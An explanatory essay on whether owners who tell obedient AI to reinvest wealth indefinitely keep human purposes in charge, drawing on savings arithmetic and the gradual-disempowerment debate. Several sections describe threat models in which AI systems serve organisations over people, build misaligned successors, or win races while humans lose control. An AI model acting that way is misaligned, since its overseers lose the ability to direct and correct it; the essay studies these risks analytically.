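# Whether owners who tell AI to accumulate now and consume later keep human ends in charge

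## What it means to accumulate now and consume later

Saving means giving up consumption now in order to have more of it later. Usually the person who saves also spends the money, when they grow old or can afford a house. But for centuries people have also handed wealth to a trustee, a church or a government fund, with orders to let it grow and release it later. If AI systems come to do most of the work of investing money and running companies, an owner could tell one of them to build up as much wealth as possible and hand it back later for human purposes. Whether human purposes stay in charge then depends on whether the wealth is ever spent on them.

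The instruction comes up in arguments about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on that worry, argues that a human owner could keep up with the competition by letting AIs earn as much as possible with no oversight. The discussion under the notes adds the plan to consume later, in which people who care about the long-run future invest everything and "eventually spend the proceeds on whatever is best", with no set date for the spending.

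### An owner and an obedient AI

Ruth, a hypothetical owner, has $100 million and wants to pay for hospitals one day. She tells her AI to reinvest everything until she tells it otherwise.

Ruth is the principal, a term from law and economics for the person or body whose instructions an AI, agent or trustee carries out. Her order is a standing instruction, which stays in force until somebody with authority withdraws it. She has left the release condition vague, meaning the date, event or decision that turns the accumulated wealth over to spending. She could have picked a date or an event, such as the fund reaching 1,000, but she made the release depend on her own decision, so spending doesn't start unless she acts.

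Suppose also that the AI never cheats her. This is usually called intent alignment. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the boss wants. The assistant may misunderstand an order, or know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, and still count as aligned, because the word describes motives and not ability.

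An aligned AI in this sense also tries to find out what its principal wants, and weighs the importance of a question against the annoyance of asking it. A machine that took Ruth's order literally would go on reinvesting even if she asked why no hospital had opened. An intent-aligned one would notice and ask her what she wanted. So the clumsy wording of her order is probably not the main danger, as long as Ruth is around to answer. The definition doesn't specify what the AI should do once there is nobody to ask. It also doesn't address whether Ruth's wishes are wise, since Christiano deliberately separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right.

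### One more year

Suppose the fund grows by 30% a year. This figure is invented and far above what ordinary investments yield, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Economists call the yearly growth of reinvested wealth the rate of return, or r.

Ruth can spend 100 on hospitals today or 130 a year from now. Thirty percent more for one year's delay looks like a good bargain, so she waits. A year later she can spend 130 at once or 169 after another year. The bargain is the same, so she waits again. The fund holds about 1,379 after ten years and about 262,000 after thirty, and one more year would still add 30%.

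Impatience could stop her. Time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which a person counts later benefits for less merely because they are later. If Ruth's ρ is 5%, next year's 130 is worth 130 / 1.05 to her today, or about 124. That beats 100, so she waits. If her ρ is 40%, the same 130 is worth about 93 and she should build now. In general she does better by waiting whenever

(1 + r) / (1 + ρ) > 1,

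that is, whenever r is larger than ρ.

That comparison doesn't depend on the size of the fund or the calendar year, so if r and ρ stay the same, whatever justified waiting the first year also justifies waiting the hundredth. With ρ at 5%, releasing the money after T years is worth 100 × (1.30 / 1.05)^T today. This value keeps rising with T, so there is no best year to stop, even though never stopping is worth nothing.

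*The Doubling Box* reduces the problem to a simple case. An immortal person holds a sealed box whose contents double every day until somebody opens it. Opening it one day later is always twice as good, but a person who never opens it gets nothing. Economists know a version of this as "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", a phrase that Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, credits to Tjalling Koopmans. People disagree about whether anyone could really get stuck in endless saving, and Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, argues that we never could.

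Ruth may have ordinary reasons to stop accumulating. Returns may fall below her time preference, which would make spending now better than waiting. Or she may have enough. *The philanthropist's paradox* sets the same puzzle for a donor who can always give more by giving later. One solution it offers is that the donor could eventually afford to solve all the world's problems, and further growth would add nothing. If Ruth's hospitals cost 1,000, the fund passes that amount in its ninth year and the AI can stop.

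The cost of the purpose may also grow, a problem the same essay raises. If the price of the hospitals rises by 10% a year, the fund overtakes it only in the fourteenth year. If the price rises by 30% a year, the fund never does. Whether there is a point at which the AI can stop accumulating also depends on how Ruth describes what she wants. If she asks for "ten hospitals in this province", she is done once the fund can pay for them. "As much good as possible" has no such limit, and it is the more natural thing to tell a very capable AI.

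### When "later" never comes

Permanent deferral means that nobody ever uses saved wealth for the purposes its owner saved it for. *The Development of a Theory of Rational Intertemporal Choice* (2006), a study of how economists came to model choices over time, points out that people who systematically postponed every reward would never see the benefits of their decisions.

Under permanent deferral, Ruth's fund keeps its wealth, perhaps more than ever and with its accounts in perfect order, but no hospital opens. Two other failures look similar. The fund might lose its money to theft, war or a bad investment, and then there would be no hospitals because there was nothing left to build them with. Or it might pay out on schedule for something nobody alive would choose, for example if Ruth ordered hospitals for one particular disease and the AI kept building them after doctors had eradicated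 it. That would be wasteful, and possibly scandalous, but the fund would still be spending its money.

From outside, a fund that will never pay out looks the same on any given day as a fund with a patient owner. To tell them apart, one has to know who could still end the accumulation and whether that person has any reason to do so.

Between Ruth's order and her hospitals there are five places where things can go wrong.

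The most obvious way the plan can fail is that Ruth dies or loses the capacity to decide. Only she can tell her AI to start spending, so it obediently goes on reinvesting. The participant under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* who describes investing everything adds that such owners might upload themselves (move their minds onto computers) to live indefinitely, if knowing how best to spend the money requires it. Uploading would keep a decision-maker in place, but it is a demanding requirement for a savings plan.

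Value drift is change over time in what a person, institution or AI pursues, away from the original intention. If Ruth at seventy decides she prefers schools to hospitals, she is using the control that the arrangement should protect. Drift is a problem when the purpose changes without anybody choosing to change it, for instance if Ruth watches a number rise for thirty years and comes to care about the number itself. The AI could drift too, even if it starts out aligned. Christiano notes that an aligned AI may make mistakes, including building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A fund that runs for decades would presumably go through many generations of software, and that mistake could happen at each handover.

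Competition may keep Ruth from ever switching from accumulating to consuming. Suppose a competitor starts with the same 100 and reinvests everything, while Ruth spends 5% of her fund at the end of each year. Her fund still grows at 23.5% a year, but her share of their combined wealth falls from a half to about 26% after twenty years and about 7% after fifty. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a related effect in a formal model. If AIs that keep more of what they produce multiply and crowd out those that share more, AI stays aligned with humans only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned variants. The competitors in that model are AIs, not their owners, so the result is only a parallel to Ruth's case.

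How much the rival matters depends on what wealth is used for. After twenty years, Ruth's fund is 68 times its original size despite her spending, so if she only wants to fund hospitals, she can ignore the rival. She can't if the rival can use a larger fortune to outbid her for scarce land or buy the government that protects her property. In that case, each year of spending makes her less safe, and it may never become safe to spend, particularly if the rival reasons the same way about her.

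Ruth's successor, whether her daughter, a board, or a newer AI, may inherit full authority over the fund along with a file that reads "reinvest everything" and never mentions hospitals. In this case somebody can still stop the reinvestment, but a conscientious successor will continue it because growth is the only job anyone ever described to them. Founders sometimes don't write down what seems obvious to them, but Ruth could have prevented this with one more sentence in the file, which makes it the most avoidable of the five cases.

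Finally, Ruth may never have wanted hospitals. She may be a power maximizer, an agent that wants growth, resources or power for their own sake. In that case, her plan to consume later was only something she said, perhaps to herself. Better alignment would not help, because her AI already does what she wants.

None of this has to be likely in any particular year. Suppose the chance that something ruins the plan for good is 3% a year. Waiting a year then multiplies Ruth's expected wealth for hospitals by 1.30 × 0.97, or about 1.26, which still beats spending now at a time preference of 5%, so she sensibly waits. After 23 years the chance that the plan is still intact is just under a half, and after a century it is about one in twenty. The 3% is invented, and real risks would not stay constant. Still, since the plan has no natural end by the reasoning above, a risk small enough to ignore each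 year can become close to a certainty over the plan's life.

### Two tests

For Ruth's AI, as for a monastery, a family trust or a state oil fund, we can ask whether anybody ever spends any of the wealth and whether living people can still change what it goes to.

The answer to the first question depends on what counts as spending. Buying more computers so that the fund can grow faster is reinvestment. This line may be hard to draw in practice. One participant in the same discussion of gradual disempowerment expects machines to have many ways of blurring consumption, trade, employment and capital investment into one another. The amount spent also matters. A fund that grows at 30% and gives away 1% of its value each year still grows at 28.7%, and nearly all of the promised benefit stays in the future.

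Human institutions can have an incentive to save now and spend later without any AI. American philanthropic institutions hold more than a trillion dollars, and Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, points out that their tax subsidies become more valuable the longer the money goes unspent. US law thus strongly encourages them to save, even in times of great need.

The second question is about living people in general, so those who decide need not include the nominal owner. A critic of the notes on gradual disempowerment cites His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its predecessors were collecting customs for the king by about the thirteenth century, and at first he had a good deal of say over the money and could use it. Officials still collect in his name, but he has lost that say. The critic fairly warns that people shouldn't expect to stay in control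 of wealth merely because it carries their name. British tax revenue still passes the second test easily, because Parliament can redirect it, whereas Ruth's fund could fail even with her name on every account.

Put together, the answers give four situations.

| | Living people can redirect the wealth | Nobody living can redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody spends some of it** | Ruth, or a successor, builds hospitals and can switch to schools | The AI builds wards for a disease that no longer exists |
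| **Nobody spends any of it** | Ruth is alive and says "not yet" | Ruth is dead and the AI reinvests forever |

The bottom right-hand corner is the clearest case of permanent deferral. The bottom left is harder to judge because it includes the patient saver, the power maximizer, and the successor who could stop accumulating but doesn't know what the money was for. The fund's accounts would look the same for all three. There is better evidence when the fund reaches a date or sum the owner named in advance, because she then has to either spend or find a reason to change that date or sum.

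## The argument that obedient AI lets owners postpone their ends safely

The case for a plan like Ruth's starts from the observation that, over long enough periods, patient people tend to end up with more of the wealth. Paul Christiano used this observation in a 2013 essay on why the distant future might be good. He argues that competition should reward patience whatever the patient people want, because anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and accumulate. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first group would be foolish to start making people happy while the second expanded unchecked. It would do better to gather resources and defend itself, as the second group does, and make people happy later. Christiano therefore thinks that many people are mostly wrong to expect long competition to breed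 selfishness on the grounds that helping others leaves less for growth.

The effect is slow at first and then overwhelming. Suppose patient people own 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest all of it at 5% a year, while everyone else spends enough that their wealth grows at only 2%. The patient group owns about 15% after a century, about 77% after two, and more than 98% after three.

History hasn't followed this arithmetic. Savings rates are nowhere near 100%, and who was rich a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. One explanation is that the most valuable resource has always been people, and nobody can own the next generation or choose its values. A founder who wants a foundation to last has to hire staff, who bring their own ideas about what it should do. But whoever builds machines can own them and, if alignment works, decide what they pursue.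 It is therefore plausible, though untested, that an economy that runs on machines would follow the arithmetic much more closely than any past economy did.

### Copying the rival

Christiano later called the competitive part of this argument the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage in a competition for influence, because they can do whatever a rival does to gain power. They and the rival would then end up with similar resources and differ only in how they use them.

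The standard illustration compares a utilitarian with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both build factories, buy land and guard their borders, so an observer couldn't tell them apart until one started making paperclips.

Christiano allows for the fact that people care about things other than the far future. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and puts all of it into gaining influence over the future, while humans start with 99% and put in only a tenth of it. The AI could then end up with nearly 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss, and thinks the majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers.

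Waiting also looks like a small sacrifice if the resources gained last long enough. Suppose expansion takes a thousand years and the resources stay usable for a million. An owner who enjoys nothing during the expansion gives up about 0.1% of the total time, while an owner who stops early to enjoy what she has might lose most of the resources to somebody faster. The figures are invented, but waiting looks better whenever the expansion eventually ends and is short compared with the time that follows.

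None of this requires humans to do the work. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and the thing valued. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once technology has matured, but it doesn't follow that human values will be uncompetitive too. Each person might have an AI that earns money and fights for them, then brings back resources for them to use as they like. He finds this idea strange in many ways but thinks it has some merit.

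Put together, the case for accumulating first has five steps:

1. Owners who reinvest gain on owners who spend.
2. An owner with good aims can use any method of growth that a rival can use.
3. Spending later instead of now costs little.
4. An aligned AI does the work, while the owner's wishes still decide what the wealth is for.
5. At some point the owner can afford to stop competing and spend.

Critics have mostly attacked the first four. The fifth gets less attention, although it is the only step in which any hospitals open.

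### Patience in the service of anything

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides the argument of Christiano's essay into three premises and doubts all of them. The premises are that the people who care most about the future will have outsized influence over it, that Christiano would judge their values only modestly worse than his own, and that the future will go well if people like that are in charge.

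To test the second premise he borrows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across all groups. A group that spreads faster than average gains share. If the only groups are short-term thinkers and well-meaning long-term thinkers, and the long-term thinkers always spread faster, their share approaches 100% however small it started. If they start at 1% and spread 50% faster, they reach about 10% in five years and 60% in ten. With a 10% advantage, their share grows much more slowly. Crawford says it reaches 5% within seven years, but by his equation that takes more than sixteen.

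Then he adds fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something terrible from it. In his example, the well-meaning start at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, the fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The well-meaning group rises to just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatics keep growing.

Crawford made these rates up, and he admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently. Fanatical movements have spread quickly in frightened societies, but well-meaning people may reason better and find it easier to cooperate. His example does establish that patience isn't enough, because the people who gain power by waiting in Christiano's argument could be fanatics.

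He also questions whether the well-meaning would use their advantage. People who take the far future seriously have more reason to worry about irreversible mistakes, and they know they might change their minds about what is valuable. They may hesitate where a short-sighted ruler would act, and that ruler's institutions can still last for centuries. Even if the well-meaning gain sole control, they might fail to align their AI, or succeed and later regret the values they gave it.

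Crawford's model tracks how values spread among people, so it applies only loosely to a fund. But simple savings arithmetic raises a similar problem, which is worse for Ruth. An owner who reinvests 99% accumulates faster than one who reinvests 90%, and an owner who reinvests everything accumulates fastest, so the process that favors patient owners most favors those who never spend anything.

### Rivals who want nothing but growth

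Carlsmith calls the agents in the extreme case locusts. They are a kind of power maximizer that only wants to grow and to consume resources as fast as it can. Suppose an agent that arrives in a new galaxy could burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would both refuse, because each wants to use the galaxy for something. The locust would accept, and might reach the next galaxy first. Here the utilitarian can't copy the locust's strategy without destroying what she was competing for.

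In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else, so they share an interest in a treaty even if they struggle to agree on one. A locust has no interest in a treaty because it already has what it wants.

Strategy-stealing can also fail in less exotic ways. Good people may refuse to lie or to exploit anybody. They have fragile human bodies to protect, which a machine rival doesn't. They may devote many resources to preventing value drift while a rival doesn't care what its successors value, or they may take time to think. It is unclear how much these disadvantages matter. In space, that depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and Carlsmith is wary of people who claim to know which.

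### What Greenblatt and his critics disagree about

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on gradual disempowerment, that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Once AI can fill these roles, they argue, economies and states lose that reason to serve people, and aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions won't be enough to restore it.

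In the online discussion of the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that he doesn't see how humans as a whole lose power if developers can align AIs with individual people at little extra cost. Shareholders and board members want to keep what they have. They can ask their AIs how a proposed change would affect their position, and vote against it if it would leave them worse off. This requires only ordinary selfishness, not public spirit or coordination. It also doesn't matter if AIs make every business decision, since "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits."

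The economics in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* supports this argument. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from newly built AIs may push them down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever remains at more than 50%. It predicts severe concentration of wealth among humans, but that is a different problem from humans losing their wealth altogether. Greenblatt also thinks the period could be very ugly, with human power grabs and mass deaths, but he doubts that it ends with no human in charge.

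One critic answered this argument with a simple model. Two groups, A and B, each consist of humans and their AI, with the humans initially in charge. The humans in A ask their AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever group is then more powerful survives. The critic predicts that A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in power.

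The argument is hard to fault within its assumptions. B's AI has fewer plans to choose from than A's, so if the two start out equal, B can at best tie. Because the winner takes all, even a tiny handicap is enough to leave B with nothing.

Greenblatt thought something like this was a reasonable model, but he wanted to change a few things. He asked why both groups couldn't survive. He proposed two AI companies, with B equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. He also had B's humans ask their AI to make the humans themselves as powerful as possible on average, without any guarantee.

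If alignment is already solved, B's AI can chase power exactly as A's does, set aside a sliver of its resources to keep the humans alive, and defer to them about what the rest is eventually for. B then wins almost half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B might stop for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. It now needs to have been more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six, and it needs the work to succeed:

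2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is three times worse than an even chance, but B takes the loss only once. Greenblatt thinks this is where he and his critic disagree. He thinks his critic expects alignment to set B back forever, whereas he thinks accepting a single loss lets B make progress.

His number is sensitive to that. If B faced a new race like this with each generation of AI, its chance of winning three in a row would be 1 in 216. A group that gave up nothing would still have only a 1 in 8 chance, so part of the damage comes from repeating winner-takes-all races.

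### A cost paid once and a cost paid every year

Dropping the winner-takes-all rule makes the difference easier to see. Let A and B start with equal wealth and grow at the same underlying rate. B loses a fraction k of its wealth at the start and a further fraction c every year, as the price of keeping its humans in charge. After T years

B's wealth / A's wealth = (1 − k)(1 − c)^T.

The growth rate cancels out. B's share of the combined wealth is then as follows, with all costs invented:

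| What B pays | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% once | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% once | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1% every year | 45% | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 5% every year | 26% | 7% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

Losing half of everything on the first day is unpleasant, but B permanently remains a major power. A loss of 1% a year is easy to overlook, yet after 69 years B has lost more than half.

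Greenblatt has the stronger argument about the most basic cost, keeping people alive. He estimates that feeding everyone would take around 1% of the world's output today. If output grew tenfold and people ate the same amount, that share would fall to around 0.1%.

A fixed annual bill affects a growing fund like a one-time cost. Suppose B's fund starts at 100, grows by 30% a year, and pays a fixed 1 at the end of each year. Paying this forever does the same damage as losing 1/0.30, or about 3.3, at the start. Against an otherwise identical rival that pays nothing, B's share settles at just over 49%. Slower growth makes the payments more damaging. At 5% a year, they are equivalent to losing 1/0.05, or 20, at the start, and B's share settles at about 44%. The dangerous costs are those that grow with the fund, because they keep reducing B's share.

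One participant in the discussion pointed out that feeding people is a low bar, and that letting everyone live as comfortably as today would take roughly all of today's output. Even that would become a smaller share of output if output keeps growing and people don't ask for more. Land is harder because nobody can make much more of it. Another analogy from the debate imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a human city and have honest human representatives. As the city gets richer, people there bid more for the forest. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then rent ruins them. If the price of a place to live rises as fast as the economy, housing belongs in the lower half of the table.

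Competition could also push owners to skimp on safety checks. Greenblatt's critic expects that being sure a new AI is aligned will remain expensive, even if alignment itself becomes easy. He imagines an obedient AI that offers to build a successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and says that an aligned successor will win the competition. An owner under pressure may accept in good faith and with full information, but after seven such offers the chance that every successor was aligned is just under half. An owner who insists on certainty each time falls behind one who doesn't. Greenblatt accepts that AIs may fail to align their successors, but he hopes that a reasonably aligned AI would work to improve the next one, so that the danger shrinks with each handover.

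The critic also worries that if AIs can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for a human decision will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt would remove the delay by letting the aligned AI decide everything, with humans keeping only the final say over what the resources are for. Ruth's only remaining power would then be to decide when to start consuming, and she could put that off for as long as she likes.

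### Races at every level

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, thought Greenblatt's objection was good because an AI that was really on its owner's side would look for ways to keep her out of destructive races. In a later discussion, he accepted that AIs aligned with one person or organisation will at some point start working on the problem of disempowerment on their principals' behalf. But he expects races to remain hard to escape because they happen at so many levels at once, between companies, between factions inside a government, and between countries.

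Another comment in the debate compares a company that spends $10,000 a month on a human and five automated workers with one that spends the same amount on ten automated workers. Investors prefer the second. A law requiring every company to employ a human could protect the first company's employee, but a country with such a law would have to compete with countries without one. Greenblatt didn't dispute that most people might lose their jobs this way. His claim concerns the investors, who are also human and aren't displaced in the example.

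The worry for investors is that growth stops being a choice. Duvenaud suggests that grabbing power is easier to distinguish from growing to keep up when change is fast than when it is slow. When change is slow, an owner can reinvest everything for decades to keep up with competitors without ever deciding to put growth ahead of her other aims.

He also doubts that owning things now secures much in the future. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These cases count against the idea that wealth preserves itself. They are weaker evidence against Ruth's version, because no aristocrat had a tireless and loyal adviser who understood cotton mills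 better than the mill owners did. But such an adviser gives nobody an edge if everyone has one.

It is an open question whether everyone's advisers could end the races together. One reply from the paper's side says the main thing to find out is whether collective action gets easier or harder as everybody gets smarter at once. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might draft a treaty that no human could have thought of. They might also race to be the first to commit to positions they can't retreat from, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse to sign anything clever for fear of a trap.

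### Whose wishes the AI carries out

Greenblatt's argument assumes that AIs answer to people. Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, thinks this assumption is wrong even about the present. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers spend much of the day serving their organisations. They do what keeps the state strong or the company growing, avoid harming citizens or shareholders too blatantly, and act on their own preferences where they can. In return they get money and status. Most of this isn't conscious, and they sincerely believe that each decision was for the best. Kulveit also doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align AI with individual people. Companies and governments will deploy most AI, and an AI that faithfully serves a company may do little for anyone connected with that company.

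Greenblatt agrees that aligning every AI with something like a charity's mission statement would be a disaster. But he doesn't believe the people who run organisations would do it, because they'd be giving away their own power, and powerful people are usually careful about that. He can imagine someone deceiving shareholders to take control, but not the most powerful people failing to ask for advice before the organisations they run have deceived them. Another participant defended ownership more directly, arguing that shareholders today often have no idea what their companies are doing but still get their returns and can spend them however they like.

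The shareholder example seems strong for someone who owns shares in many companies and sells a few when she needs money. Ruth's case is closer to Kulveit's description. She has one fund with one job, and after thirty years she is as much its chief executive as its owner. She could still decide to start consuming, but she has reasons not to, because her staff, her reputation and her daily routine all depend on the fund continuing to grow.

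Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised a problem that remains even if each AI serves one person and understands her perfectly. If people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it, which he half-seriously calls a law of conservation of wisdom. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have warned him. Byrnes supposes that he didn't ask, or didn't listen, and sees no reason why an AI adviser would have changed that. Early in the Covid pandemic, American officials made it illegal to test people for the virus. An AI would have strongly objected if asked whether that was a good idea, but Byrnes doubts that anybody would have asked that. Junior officials would have asked about the standard procedure, and senior ones about how to avoid embarrassment.

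Byrnes disagrees with Christiano and others, who reason that if a person ends up miserable or dead and her AI could have prevented it, the AI can't have been aligned with her. He argues that people want incompatible things, especially when the present conflicts with the future. A person may want a good life in thirty years and also want, every day, to avoid disruption. An AI that respects the daily wish is following her preferences, whatever the result. Likewise, an AI can follow its owner's preference for another year of growth now even though the owner also wants hospitals eventually.

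Developers could build an AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse on reflection. It might tell Ruth, firmly and repeatedly, that she will never spend the money. Byrnes would welcome something like this, but he notes that the wisdom then comes from the developers, and that an AI built to make its owner wiser is steering her. The people who most need such an AI may also refuse to buy it.

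One reply to Byrnes, which borrows from Christiano, is that not everyone has to listen to good advice. Only those who listen will keep their influence, so the damage is again a one-time loss. If only 1% of people listen, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold. That would be dreadful but not a total loss, and the 1% could help the others. Byrnes answered that some problems can't be solved when only some people listen. For example, if half of all decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half think treaties are stupid, the race goes on.

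### The right to spend and the decision to spend

Neither side expects human workers to stay competitive, and both can imagine AIs that do as they're told. They disagree mainly about two premises: that the cost of keeping humans in charge doesn't grow with their wealth, and that AIs will answer to people who look after their own interests. Greenblatt is probably right that some humans keep control if both premises hold. If either is false, the lower half of the table or Kulveit's loyal chief executive is a better guide.

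Even if he is right about both, he has shown only that some human keeps the *right* to spend. That person may not use it, because spending sets them back in a race. Ruth's 5% a year for hospitals shrinks her share exactly as a 5% alignment cost would, and her AI would have to tell her so if she asked for honest advice on how to stay ahead. It would give the same advice every year for as long as her rival keeps reinvesting.

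Ruth can partly avoid this problem by spending a fixed amount each year instead of postponing all her spending. Like food, a fixed amount of spending costs a fast-growing fund little. If she spends 5 a year on hospitals from the start, out of a fund of 100 growing at 30%, her share against a rival who spends nothing settles at about 45%. She gives up some influence but gets hospitals every year. If her spending grows in line with the fund, however, she steadily falls behind.

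That requires the rival to spend as well. If both give away 5% a year, neither gains on the other, and two owners who each want to use their money someday have good reason to agree to this, provided each can check the other's accounts. A locust would never agree, so Ruth would need enough other people on her side to limit its growth by force or by law. Christiano's tax on savers would be one way to do it, although it would fall on her own fund too.

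## When accumulation becomes the aim

A deal between two owners to spend at the same rate works only if both still want to spend. People who save for a purpose don't always keep that purpose. Ruth started out wanting hospitals, but by the time she can safely stop competing, she may have watched her fund grow for decades.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes described the "purposive" man, who cares more about the remote results of his actions than about their quality or their effect on the people around him. In Keynes's example, the man doesn't love his cat, only the cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. Keynes thought such a man was trying to secure a kind of immortality for his actions by pushing their purpose ever further into the future.

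He illustrated this with a scene from the children's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor calls on a professor about a bill that has doubled every year and is now £2,000. The professor offers to pay at once, or to pay £4,000 if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor waits, and the professor tells the children that he will never have to pay. The tailor's choice is like the one in the doubling box, except that somebody else has the use of the money while he waits.

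Keynes's essay is also a plan to accumulate now and consume later. He expected living standards in the richer countries to rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, by about 2030, which might end the struggle for subsistence. Until then, people had to keep treating avarice as useful. Afterwards they could work three hours a day and regard the love of owning money as a mental illness. In the United States, output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013), but the average working year shrank only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. Americans consumed a great deal along the way, so they weren't deferring permanently, but they took little of the gain as leisure.

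Keynes had seen one reason why they might not. He argued that growth can satisfy the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, but not the desire to be better off than the neighbours. He also thought it would stay reasonable to be purposive on behalf of others after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. That exception covers Ruth, because hospitals are for others, so she could read the whole essay and think it didn't apply to her.

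Max Weber and Karl Marx had already described accumulation without a further purpose. Weber's "capitalist spirit", as Francis (2008) summarises it, is an innate desire to be frugal and accumulate wealth throughout life. Marx put more weight on competition, which he argued forces capitalists to keep expanding their capital just to preserve it, whatever they personally want.

### Eleven chocolates

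People might also lose sight of a purpose simply because they don't think about it while they are busy earning. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues tested this in *Overearning* (2013).

Each participant sat alone at a computer with a headset for two five-minute phases, according to the procedure quoted in Bownds (2013). In the first phase, participants could listen to pleasant piano music, which represented leisure, or press a key to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood, which represented work. They earned a chocolate by hearing the noise enough times, but they couldn't eat any until the second phase, and they knew beforehand that they couldn't take leftovers home. This removed the usual good reasons for earning more than one needs, such as saving for emergencies or leaving money to heirs.

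Some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and others for every 120. The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. Earning four chocolates took 80 noises at the high rate and 480 at the low one, but the high earners averaged about 215 noises and the low earners about 300. The low earners seem to have worked somewhat harder, but far less than six times as hard. Hsee's team concluded that people worked until they felt tired, not until they had enough, and called this "mindless accumulation".

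Four chocolates does seem to have been enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that the researchers described the procedure to a separate group, who most often said four would satisfy them. But HuffPost reports that the participants made the prediction themselves, and that their average was 3.75. If HuffPost's account is right, the high earners had just worked out how many chocolates they could eat and still earned almost three times as many, so thinking about the purpose of earning them didn't help.

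In the second experiment, asking participants beforehand how many jokes they wanted did help. They worked to earn jokes, which a computer then showed them within a fixed three minutes, so anybody who earned too many had too little time to read them. The best number was 6.6 on average. Participants who went straight to work earned 11.3, while those who were asked first earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end.

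A further experiment capped some participants' earnings at 12 chocolates, about three times what people wanted to eat. Each chocolate now took ten noises to earn. At 12 chocolates, the capped group received a message that they had reached the limit, while the others learned that they could continue. The capped group could still press the key for the noise, but they mostly chose the music, and they rated themselves happier than the people who had no limit.

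Ten minutes in a laboratory may establish little about how people handle a fortune. Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, a hostile critique from a management consultancy, objects that the study was narrow and the generalisation far too wide. Hsee is more careful than the newspapers were. He regards the stripped-down setting as an advantage, because overearning that survives the removal of every good reason must be real, but he also told Chicago Booth Review, "We’re not claiming our result directly applies to real life", and hoped that others would run field studies. Participants who overearned also lost only some chocolate and a few minutes to sawing noises, and people may think harder when they have more to lose.

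This explanation would be bad news for Ruth if it applied to her. The high earners stopped because they got tired, but her AI doesn't get tired, and she doesn't have to listen to any noise. The remedy is easy to copy, though. Before the AI starts, it could ask her how much she needs, then remind her of her answer when the fund reaches that amount.

### Wealth in the utility function

Ruth might answer that no amount is enough, and the saving habits of the very rich suggest that she wouldn't be unusual.

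In the life-cycle model, the standard economic account of saving, people save while they work and spend in retirement. The simplest version implies that rich and poor save the same share of their income. A bequest model adds the wish to pay for the consumption of one's heirs. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998), the Johns Hopkins economist Christopher Carroll starts from evidence that households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share. He argues that no model in which wealth exists only to pay for somebody's future consumption can explain how the richest households behave.

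His solution was to let people want wealth itself. A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them, and usually only consumption counts. Carroll's argument is easiest to see in a toy version, with invented numbers. A household divides its lifetime resources between consumption c and wealth w that it keeps until death, both in units of $100,000, so as to make this as large as possible:

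U = −1/c + ln(w + 100)

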